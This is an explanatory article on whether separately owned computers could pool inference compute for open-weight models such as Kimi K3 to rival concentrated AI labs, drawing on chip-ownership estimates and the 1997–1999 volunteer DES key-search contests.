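# Pooling inference compute among holders of open-weight AI models: can dispersed machines match a concentrated owner?

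## Why would holders of open weights need to pool their computers?

Pooling inference compute means combining separately owned computers to run an AI model at a scale none of the owners could reach alone. The idea applies to open-weight models. A large language model is essentially an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model can predict and write text. Most American developers keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model privately or change it. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Stanford computer scientist James Landay cautions that "open weight" means less openness than "open source", since the training data and the model's history may stay secret.

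Downloading a model's weights is relatively easy, but inference, which means running the trained model to produce output, needs a great deal of equipment. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in files totaling 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A one-gigabit home connection could download the files in about three and a half hours, but a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold only about a fiftieth of the data.

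### From a question to an answer

Suppose a tenant pastes a forty-page lease into K3 and asks which clauses let the landlord raise the rent. Software first splits the text into perhaps 25,000 tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one.

In the next phase, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, handling many tokens at once. It stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache, so it does not have to reprocess the lease for each new word of the answer. The cache sits in the memory of the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) and grows with the text.

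The next stage is decode, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it. For every token, the weights in use must move from memory to the processor. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) points out that in many setups on people's own machines, moving the weights takes longer than the arithmetic. Bandwidth is the amount of data that a chip's memory or a network link can move per second.

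K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, 16 of K3's 896 sub-networks, or "experts", are active at a time. 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, puts the number of active weights at 104 billion. The files average a little over half a byte per weight, so the hardware has to read about 58 gigabytes to produce one token. With memory that moves a terabyte per second, one user could get at most about 17 tokens per second, and only if the whole model fit in that memory.

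The tenant cares about latency, the delay before the answer arrives. A property company with 100,000 leases to check cares more about throughput, the total tokens per second across all its requests. Data centres get high throughput partly through batching, which means serving many requests each time they read the weights. A set of computers can have high throughput but poor latency, and this difference matters a lot for pools.

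### The counterweight argument

Much of the interest in pooling comes from a worry about concentrated power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but a small group with exclusive access to such AI might not. The report argues that a takeover would still be hard if everyone had the same capabilities, because "different actors could keep each other in check". But it predicts that rising costs will leave few companies at the frontier, and that a handful of executives or officials within them may get access that nobody else has.

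Open weights seem to answer this directly, but only for models that developers publish. Once a model's weights are public, no one has exclusive use of it, and the developer cannot take it back. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the best open model about six months behind the closed frontier, and Forethought warns that a gap of months could become enormous once AI speeds up AI research. Forethought also does not recommend publishing everything. It would share strategic abilities widely but have several government bodies oversee military ones.

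Even if a frontier model were fully public, the chips needed to run it would stay with their current owners. Forethought imagines a leading project running millions of copies of its system in parallel, and the number of copies depends on the number of chips. A holder with the same weights and a thousandth of the chips can run roughly a thousandth of the copies, too few to be much of a check on anyone. If many small holders pooled their chips, their combined compute might offset that of one large owner.

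### When the answer depends on how long the model runs

The compute gap matters more when a good answer takes more inference. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, did better on hard problems when it wrote out more reasoning before answering. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, asked what would follow if most new capability came this way.

If a model's ability comes from long inference rather than training, each user has to supply compute for every question, instead of benefiting from the compute the developer used before release. Open weights would then be worth less to the people who hold them and, for the same reason, less dangerous to others if misused.

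Ord offers a rule of thumb for the size of the effect, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective scale = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose two holders have identical weights, but one can use 100 times as much compute on each question. Those two orders of magnitude of inference compute are equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, so that holder gets answers as if from a model trained with about 25 times the compute. Equal access to the weights therefore no longer means equal capability.

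Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula. Extra inference helps most with tasks whose answers someone can check, such as mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. Many methods also reach a point where more compute stops helping, though laboratories keep pushing that point further out. A developer can instead use the additional inference during training, for example to generate better training data, so that anyone who downloads the weights gets the gains. Moonshot has partly taken both approaches with K3, which was the largest open model to date and launched with its maximum thinking effort as the default.

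Part of Ord's argument favours pools, because inference spreads between locations much more easily than training, which benefits greatly from having all its chips in one data centre. Heavier use of inference means small holders need more compute, but they have some hope of assembling inference compute from scattered machines. Ord had large sites in mind, though, so the work may not spread as easily over home internet connections.

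### Does openness without compute spread power?

In an August 2026 post, Anthropic head Dario Amodei called open-weight models a bit better than closed ones but said they merely shift the concentration of power to those with the most chips, according to Ma's summary in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, replied that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Sacks may be right about what ought to happen, but his reply does not address Amodei's point about chips.

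Amodei's objection deserves some suspicion because his company sells access to closed models, but academics with no such product make it too. Lee and colleagues trace it to work by Widder and others, who argued that even the most open model does not allow meaningful participation while a few firms hold the capacity to train and run models. Supporters of open weights partly concede the point. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by more than a hundred companies, argues that competition from open models keeps AI's gains from being "concentrated in a few hands", but it first asks policymakers to widen access to compute for startups and researchers.

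Moonshot launched Kimi K3, one of the world's strongest models, on its own service in mid-July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 19 July it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than its top American rivals, according to Shen's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026). In WPXI's *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, attributed the pause mainly to Moonshot's failure to anticipate demand, but agreed that the company lacked the chips for the surge.

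At that stage nobody else could help, because the weights were still private. When they came out on 27 July, Willison found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had predicted this, telling Scientific American that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity" in which others have invested. The best reply to the critics is that one company's shortage no longer affected everyone, because a customer whom one host turned away could go to another.

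But the power did not spread very far. Most of the seven charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the new hosts added capacity but did not lower the price at first. 张 argues that the companies supplying computing infrastructure gain most from the release, since few others can meet the hardware requirements; the article's Chinese headline puts the minimum "entry ticket" at 2 million yuan. Moonshot also kept some control over the larger hosts. Its licence requires any business that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if the business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million a year. A volunteer pool with no revenue would fall below that threshold, but Interconnected, a technology blog, reckons that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it.

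Inference is also getting cheaper. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an estimate that the cost of inference at the level of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If that trend continues, a small group may soon be able to afford what only a large company can afford this year. Gomes is wary of this conclusion because someone who buys cheap inference from a foreign provider still depends on that provider, and only about 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs. The counterweight argument has a further problem because inference gets cheaper for the concentrated actor too, so small holders can do more without closing the gap.

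People who run models on their own machines don't need a cloud provider. To study how far this independence extends, Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 accepted code changes to llama.cpp, free software that lets ordinary computers run open models. Running models locally does widen participation, but individuals' share of the changes fell from roughly 65% in the early quarters to about 30% by 2026 as companies became more involved. In February 2026, the core team joined Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models. People who own their hardware still rely on others for the software to run models on it, and so would a pool.

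### Kinds of pool, and what it means to match

Separately owned computers can work together in several ways. In a volunteer network, people donate spare computing time to a project whose organisers hand out the work. In a peer-to-peer inference system, the participants' machines run a model jointly. Each machine typically holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. On a GPU marketplace, owners rent out their GPUs for money or crypto-tokens (unrelated to the tokens a model reads). In a compute cooperative, members jointly own or fund computing capacity and govern its use. Each participating computer, or group of closely connected GPUs, is called a node.

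A pool matches a concentrated actor if it does the same job with the same model in a comparable time. Substituting a smaller model that fits on home hardware doesn't count. The job has to be specific, because a pool might keep up on 100,000 separate leases but fall far behind on one long chain of reasoning. A pool that takes a year to finish what a data centre finishes in an afternoon has not matched it, even if the output is identical.

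A counterweight to a concentrated owner might not need to match it. Alderson argues in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that a cheap and credible alternative restrains incumbents' prices even if it isn't as good as their product. The founders of Gonka, a decentralised inference network, who have an obvious interest in the matter, wrote in Fortune (2026) that such a network need not beat the largest cloud companies on their own terms.

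## How much computing power could dispersed holders bring together?

A pool cannot do more work than its members' chips allow, whether it aims to match a concentrated owner or only to keep one in check. It delivers less than that when machines drop out, run inefficiently or need checking.

Much of what the public knows about the world's AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put cumulative AI chip sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is a data-centre GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. Its peak rate is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). To convert a quantity of another chip to H100e, Epoch divides that chip's peak rate by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips.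 It counts only "dense" operations and ignores the higher speeds that makers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

Some of the 20 million were still in crates or unfinished data centres. Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, depending on whether installation takes two quarters or one.

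Epoch's breakdown by owner stops at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a great deal since. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total roughly tripled during 2025, which implies that buyers added some 13 million H100e that year. If additions grew 2.5-fold again, buyers would add about 33 million in 2026, bringing cumulative sales to more than 50 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 large sites held 12 million H100e in July 2026, about 27% of the world's deployed compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, although the count includes sites still under construction. Epoch's ownership shares are therefore a better guide to the present than its totals.

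### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Nvidia does not publish a list of its customers, so these figures are estimates. Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using financial analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they design for themselves.

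OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures because they rent nearly all the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates the compute that five leading developers were using for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
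| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% to 51% of the chips then running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI account for 3.5 million of that, which is consistent with Epoch's May estimate that the three together had fewer than 4 million.

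The OpenAI figure is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch calculated how many chips that could run, based on each server's power draw and the chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, gave 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic estimate is less reliable because it depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much capacity its rival had.

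At the end of 2025, the best-supplied laboratory used about a tenth of the world's working AI chips. To match it, a pool needed about 1.7 million H100e on paper. That target is rising quickly. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and in May Epoch expected it to roughly quadruple again in 2026, to about 7 million H100e. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

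### What the five largest owners leave over

If five companies owned 71% of 20 million H100e, everyone else owned about 5.8 million. Epoch can put names to part of this remainder:

- CoreWeave, the largest of the specialised clouds that rent out AI chips, had about 852,000 H100e, including some awaiting installation.
- xAI had about 550,000 in its two Memphis data centres.
- Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world total through official channels, or about a million.
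- Tesla reported 120,000 for training.

That leaves roughly 3.3 million H100e. Epoch AI says the likely owners include dozens of smaller clouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, companies that buy chips to run their own models, and research bodies such as the American national laboratories. Epoch has no full breakdown and gives no figure for universities. Chips smuggled into China, which Epoch estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e, are probably part of this remainder.

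Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the United States support. These projects made up about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Companies own most of them, so states own less computing power than the term suggests. Many of these companies are themselves specialised clouds.

CoreWeave has also cited an estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 specialised clouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 together hold less than 0.9 million H100e, and a large part of the 3.3 million must belong to many small owners and to firms in Asia. An organiser would have to negotiate with a great many of these owners to assemble even one million H100e.

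The large laboratories already use some of the remainder. OpenAI and Meta rent from CoreWeave. Microsoft rents capacity from specialised clouds and passes some of it on to its own customers. xAI is also a frontier developer, and in 2026 it agreed to rent to Anthropic all of its first Memphis data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of the second. Nobody has published the exact share of the remainder that the laboratories rent. A cautious estimate that excludes xAI and CoreWeave altogether is still about 4.4 million H100e, or two and a half times what OpenAI was using.

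At the end of 2025, the data-centre chips held outside any one laboratory were enough, on paper, to match it, but their owners had bought them for other purposes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) suggested that a significant fraction of the world's AI compute might sit idle for long periods, and so be available to a pool. Later evidence makes that less likely. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026. An owner with a spare data-centre GPU can now rent it out at a good price, so a pool would have to outbid other customers or give owners another reason to choose it.

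Location also limits how much compute dispersed holders could pool. Bogaart and colleagues estimate from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Holders in all other countries would have the remaining 18% to draw on, and American cloud companies own some of that because they often build abroad.

### Home computers

Epoch's counts cover only data-centre chips, not the gaming PCs and Macs that many people picture in a volunteer pool. Home machines are typically much weaker than an H100, but there are many of them.

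Nvidia's RTX 4060, a mid-range gaming card from 2023, peaks at about 121 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, or a sixteenth of an H100. The RTX 5090, its top gaming card of 2025, reaches about 838 trillion, or 0.42 H100e. Matching OpenAI's fleet of December 2025 would take about 28.5 million RTX 4060s or 4.1 million RTX 5090s, all running at once.

If 100 million home PCs (an illustrative round number) each had a card like the RTX 4060, together they would provide about 6.1 million H100e, as much as all five laboratories were using at the end of 2025. That total is large mainly because it assumes that every owner takes part. If one owner in a hundred joined a pool, it would have 61,000 H100e, or 3.5% of OpenAI's share.

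Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic for the largest models. An RTX 4060 has 8 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 5090 has 32, so holding Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take 195 of the smaller cards or 49 of the larger ones, with no space left for the KV cache. A million RTX 4060s, a pool of 61,000 H100e, could hold at most about 5,100 copies of K3.

Macs have the opposite strengths. Apple sold its 2025 Mac Studio with up to 512 gigabytes of memory shared by the processor and graphics chip, so four with that much memory could hold K3. The graphics chip performs roughly 30 trillion operations per second, only about 1.5% of an H100e, but the memory moves about 0.8 terabytes per second, about a quarter of an H100's 3.35. That Mac is therefore far more useful for decode than its H100e rating implies.

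The same problem affects every count in H100e. Epoch AI warns that its conversions are approximate and work best for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. For inference, H100e can also understate the big owners' capacity. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Newer data-centre chips have improved more at inference than their arithmetic ratings show, so a pool of older chips is further behind than an H100e comparison would suggest.

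### How large real pools have become

The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates protein movement to help drug research. At its peak in 2020 it reached 2.43 exaFLOP/s, or 2.43 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Epoch notes that this was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined.

Folding@home's peak equals about 1,200 H100s by simple division, given that a million H100e comes to about 1,979 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits. The units can make that peak seem closer to a modern data centre's capacity than it is.

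That figure understates Folding@home's computing power, because protein simulations mostly use 32-bit numbers, and each 32-bit calculation takes more work than an 8-bit one. An H100's standard 32-bit rate is only about 67 trillion calculations per second, so matching Folding@home at protein simulation would take some 36,000 H100s. That number is too generous for language models, since many home machines in 2020 lacked the circuits for fast 8-bit calculation. Folding@home reported a rate it actually achieved, though, while an H100's rating is a peak that real work never sustains. The fair equivalent lies between the two figures, and even 36,000 H100e would be 2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

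Pools that train AI models have been smaller still. The largest active network Epoch found in December 2025 was Templar, which was training a model with 72 billion weights. It achieved an effective 0.9 exaFLOP/s, about 300 times less than the 300 exaFLOP/s that Epoch attributes to a frontier data centre. Epoch assumes that the data centre's chips run at 30% of their peak. At the same efficiency, Templar would have needed about 1,500 H100s working at 8 bits, or 3,000 at 16 bits.

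Inference is easier to spread over the internet than training, so an inference pool might attract more computing power than these networks have. To train its INTELLECT-2 model, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes to generate attempts at problems and a separate group of machines to train the model on the results. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training. The project showed that hundreds of machines could contribute inference to a shared job, but its model had only 32 billion weights, about one-ninetieth of K3's total.

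### How far such networks could grow

Decentralised training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest conventional runs have recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch thinks the engineering could probably work but doubts that the organisers could gather enough chips. That doubt applies equally to inference.

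Epoch used two precedents to judge how large a decentralised network might get. One was Folding@home, to which volunteers donated computing power. A network running at Folding@home's peak rate for 100 days could do about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation.

Epoch uses Bitcoin to show how much capital a network without a central owner can attract by paying participants. The people and companies that maintain the currency compete to make vast numbers of guesses, and the network rewards the winners with new coins. IREN, a mining company, told investors in late 2024 that installing equipment capable of 10¹⁸ guesses per second cost about $30 million. The whole network was making about 943 times that many, so Epoch valued its equipment at roughly $30 billion. Bitcoin machines can only mine, so they couldn't run a language model, but the same money spent on AI chips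 would pay for a site of about one gigawatt.

Epoch concluded from these cases that the largest decentralised training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times. The range depends heavily on the starting point. Folding@home's peak is 30 times the rate of a network running at about 0.08 exaFLOP/s, but less than three times that of Templar, which was already running at 0.9. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt site could complete a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ calculations, which over 100 days is about 350 exaFLOP/s, or nearly 400 times Templar's rate. A range of 3 to 400 times therefore fits the largest network better. This correction doesn't change Epoch's wider conclusion that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

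Bitcoin is the more encouraging precedent, but it took a financial reward to build, and many of its miners are companies with industrial sites. Its equivalent in AI capacity, one gigawatt, would have been about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, so a pool would need to attract ten times as much capital as Bitcoin has to keep up.

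## What did volunteers achieve by pooling computers to break DES?

Between 1997 and 1999, volunteers with tens of thousands of ordinary PCs competed to break DES, a US government cipher. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a small non-profit, built a single machine for the same task. Both did the work in public and published their speeds, so we can make a real comparison between a pool and a concentrated owner, which is usually only hypothetical.

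The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM designed, the National Security Agency (NSA) modified, and the US government adopted in 1977. It scrambles a message with a secret key, and the same key unscrambles it. The key has 56 bits, each a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. The simplest attack, called brute force, is to try them one after another.

### A job that divides perfectly

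A wrong key gives no clue to the right one, so a thousand computers can each search a thousandth of the keys without exchanging results along the way. To test a key, a computer decrypts part of the message and looks for readable text, which takes about a millionth of a second.

DESCHALL, the pool that won the first contest, needed very little central equipment. *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (Curtin and Dolske, 1998), written by two DESCHALL organisers, describes a single "key server", an already slow IBM computer on a 28.8-kilobit modem line. A volunteer's program, or client, asked the server for a block of keys, tested them, reported that none worked and asked for more. Blocks ranged from about 4 million to a billion keys, and clients adjusted the size so that each block took about half an hour. The server could handle around 10,000 clients because together they sent it only five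 or six requests a second.

One decryption is enough to detect a false claim to have found the key. A false "not found" does more harm, because the server crosses off a block of keys that may include the right one. DESCHALL's clients therefore sent extra data calculated during the search, which let the server verify that they had tested the block. Checksums caught messages damaged in transit.

### Recruiting for the first contest

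RSA Data Security, an encryption company, opened the first contest in January 1997 with a $10,000 prize. Peter Trei recalled in *DES* (Trei, 2004) that he had proposed the contest to the company a few months earlier. Rocke Verser, a contract programmer in Colorado, announced DESCHALL on 18 February.

Volunteers could instead join a parallel RSA contest to break a cipher called RC5. Barrett, posting to a cryptography mailing list that month, thought people found it easier and more exciting to join. The RC5 organisers published statistics, while programs for attacking DES were hard to find. DESCHALL later published its own rankings and offered 40 versions of its client for different computers. The clients used only idle processor time, so average speeds rose at weekends. Where company firewalls blocked the clients' messages, DESCHALL's organisers supplied software that disguised them as web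 traffic. Sun Microsystems, the fifth-largest contributor, relied entirely on this software.

Better software also made the pool faster. Programmers hand-tuned the clients until a 200-megahertz Pentium, an ordinary PC processor, could test about a million keys a second. A later version reached 5.3 million on a 500-megahertz Alpha workstation.

American export rules kept DESCHALL from distributing its software outside the United States and Canada. A Swedish team could recruit worldwide and had searched nearly 10 quadrillion keys by the end, according to Gering (1997), *DESCHALL Press Release*. Curtin later listed SolNET, SGI and the DES Violation Group among the other efforts. Rivalry probably attracted volunteers, but teams that didn't share a list of finished blocks could repeat each other's searches. DESCHALL's fastest client code stayed secret for ten years, according to Interhack's *DESCHALL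 Source Code Released*.

On 17 June 1997, a 90-megahertz Pentium in Salt Lake City found the key, and its operator's share of the prize was $4,000. The Pentium tested about 250,000 keys a second, so an average search would have taken it some 4,600 years alone. DESCHALL's machines had by then tried 17.7 quadrillion keys, just under a quarter of the total. Accounts usually say the search took 96 days, which fits a start in mid-March. The contest had been open for 139 days.

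### From 96 days to 22 hours

RSA repeated the contest in January 1998, this time with a prize that depended on speed. The winner was distributed.net, a volunteer group that had solved the 56-bit RC5 contest the previous October. McNett (1998), in *The secret message is*, announced that the group had won after "39 days", although the start and finish times in the same message are just over 40 days apart. The group was unlucky and had to try 88% of the keys.

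EFF entered the next round in July with a machine known as Deep Crack. An ordinary PC controlled about 1,500 custom chips, which contained some 37,000 search circuits. Each circuit tested 2.5 million keys a second. The chips rejected almost every wrong key, and software on the PC checked the few that looked promising. Deep Crack found the answer in 56 hours, ahead of distributed.net, which was searching for the same key. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) puts the budget at about $210,000, including $130,000 for parts. The core team had fewer than ten people, none of them full-time, and volunteers wrote the control software.

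In January 1999 the two sides worked together. According to EFF (1999), Deep Crack and nearly 100,000 PCs found the next key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, and were testing 245 billion keys a second at the time. They had tried about 24% of the possible keys, Tech Monitor reported.

A search can find the right key at any point, but on average it tests half the keys. The expected time in seconds is therefore 2⁵⁵, or 3.6 × 10¹⁶, divided by the number of keys tested per second. The last column of the table gives this time at the highest recorded speed for each contest.

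| Contest won | Searcher | Time taken | Share of keys tried | Top speed (keys per second) | Expected time at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1997 | DESCHALL | 96 days | 25% | 7 billion | 60 days |
| February 1998 | distributed.net | 40 days | 88% | 34 billion | 12 days |
| July 1998 | Deep Crack | 56 hours | 25% | 93 billion | 4.5 days |
| January 1999 | Both together | 22 hours | 24% | 245 billion | 41 hours |

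Three of the four searches found the key sooner than average, and luck exaggerated Deep Crack's lead over distributed.net. Deep Crack finished about 17 times as fast as distributed.net had in February, but its top speed was only 2.7 times as high. Most of the remaining difference came from where the keys happened to lie in the search order, though the pool had also averaged only about half its top speed over the contest. NIST (1999), the American standards agency, warned that Deep Crack's average search would take twice as long as the 56 hours it took in the contest.

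### A cheap machine and a growing pool

In July 1998, Deep Crack was testing keys about as fast as 93,000 PCs with 200-megahertz Pentiums could. The project's whole budget came to a little over $2 for each PC the machine matched.

EFF's *Overview*, the first chapter of its book about the machine, explains that DES runs slowly in software but fast in dedicated circuits. The processors of the time did very little in parallel, whereas a custom chip can repeat the same small circuit many times. Curtin and Dolske had already conceded that their method was inefficient by comparison, but the computers it used already existed and cost the project essentially nothing.

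By the January 1999 contest, the volunteers' PCs were together faster than Deep Crack, the machine that had beaten them in July, assuming it still ran at its July speed. At that speed, Deep Crack supplied 93 billion of the 245 billion keys per second. The PCs supplied the other 152 billion, more than four times distributed.net's peak eleven months earlier.

EFF could easily have regained the lead by building a second machine. It had already paid for the design, and it estimated that doubling the money would roughly double the speed. A second set of parts would have cost about $130,000 and brought the two machines to a combined speed of about 185 billion keys a second. The volunteers couldn't buy speed this way and had to recruit tens of thousands more computer owners.

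### How far the volunteers affected policy

DESCHALL was the first team known to have publicly broken a DES message by brute force. Officials used its success to argue that the cipher was strong. Nine days after the team found the key, FBI director Louis Freeh and NSA deputy director William Crowell testified to a House of Representatives committee. According to EFF's account of the hearing, Crowell said that 78,000 computers had needed 96 days to read one message, and that finding a 64-bit key with the same effort would have taken 7,000 years.

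Both numbers were misleading. The 78,000 were all the internet addresses that had ever contacted DESCHALL, and no more than about 14,000 did so on any one day. Crowell's estimate was about a hundred times too high. A 64-bit key has 256 times as many possibilities as a 56-bit one, so the 96-day search would have taken 67 years.

Within days of the DESCHALL win, Gering complained that the press release had stressed how much effort the break took, so the news coverage implied that DES was safe. In March 1998 Robert Litt, a Justice Department official, made the same case to senators, telling them that the FBI did not have 14,000 computers to spend four months on one message.

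EFF built Deep Crack to refute such claims, and the machine had a much clearer effect on policy. According to a NIST notice in the Federal Register (1999), the agency still told federal bodies after the first break that DES was adequate for many applications. After Deep Crack, NIST wrote that it could "no longer support" DES for many applications, citing the machine's cost and its 56-hour search. It proposed Triple DES, a stronger version, as the standard.

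The volunteers' influence on that decision was mostly indirect. Their result gave officials an argument that EFF then set out to disprove with hardware. NIST had begun work on a successor to DES on 2 January 1997, weeks before the first contest opened, so the contests did not prompt that work. Trei gave the pools more credit, writing in *Thoughts on the demise of DES* (Trei, 1998) that they had done "severe damage" before Deep Crack struck the "fatal blow".

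Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, said in EFF's press release that large internet collaborations cannot be hidden (*"EFF DES Cracker" machine brings honesty to crypto debate*, posted by Gilmore, 1998). Nobody could therefore use one to attack a real secret message, but the owner of a machine like Deep Crack could work unobserved.

### How long volunteers stay

The DES searches lasted at most a few months. Distributed.net's next RC5 contest, with a 64-bit key, called for 256 times as much work as the 56-bit one, as The New York Times' *Cracked Code Reveals Security Limits* (1997) noted. The group finished it in 2002 after 1,757 days, having tried about 85% of the keys. Its announcement, *Distributed.net completes RC5-64 project* (2002), reports 331,252 participants. A computer in Tokyo had returned the winning key on 14 July, but the organisers did not notice until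 12 August because a script on their side was broken.

The search sped up as it went on. The first half of the keys took 1,331 days, or about 44 months, to search (Trei, 2001, *RC5-64 attack reaches 50% mark*), and another 35% took about 14 months. A volunteer pool can speed up without gaining members, because members replace their old computers with much faster ones.

The participant count includes everyone who ever took part, regardless of how long they stayed. At its peak the pool tested 270 billion keys a second, which distributed.net equated to about 46,000 of that year's desktop PCs. Anyone planning a pool from sign-up figures would badly overestimate the computing power available on a given day.

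Some volunteers do stay for a long time. In December 2002, distributed.net began searching for a 72-bit RC5 key, a task 256 times harder again. A team of Acorn computer enthusiasts was still contributing 15 years later, according to the Acorn User Group's *Weekly Statistics* (2017). By March 2026, the project had still covered only about 16% of the keys. Loyal volunteers can keep a job going for decades even when the pool is too slow to finish it in a useful time.

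### Key search compared with AI inference

Inference has some of the features that made key search so easy to share:

- **Separate jobs.** A pool could hand out 100,000 leases much as DESCHALL handed out blocks of keys, because the answer about one lease does not depend on the others.
- **Small messages.** A forty-page lease is roughly 100 kilobytes of text and the answer is usually shorter, so a home connection can carry both.
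- **Mixed hardware.** Fast and slow machines can work side by side if each takes new jobs at its own pace.

It lacks several others:

- **A small program.** The PC that found the first DES key had 16 megabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights take up nearly 100,000 times as much.
- **Independent steps.** Any key can be the next one to test, but a model writes its answer in order, so a thousand machines can't each write a thousandth of it at the same time.
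- **An instant check.** One decryption proves that a key is right. Reading a lease summary does not prove that it is correct, although computers can check some mathematical proofs and programs.
- **Tolerance of lost work.** If DESCHALL wrongly crossed off a billion-key block, the chance that it held the answer was about 1 in 67 million. If a pool loses a lease, its owner gets no answer for that lease.
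- **Patience.** A client could spend half an hour on a block, but a person in conversation with a model expects a reply within seconds.
- **Nothing to hide.** RSA published the scrambled messages for anyone to attack. A tenant may not want strangers to read the lease.

Today's volunteers also start with more suitable hardware. Each Deep Crack chip was cheap and did the work of about 60 ordinary PCs, whereas gaming cards are much closer in speed to data-centre GPUs and are built for the same kind of parallel calculation. But a competitor such as Anthropic, which spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute, is far richer than EFF was.

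## Which AI jobs can be divided among separate machines?

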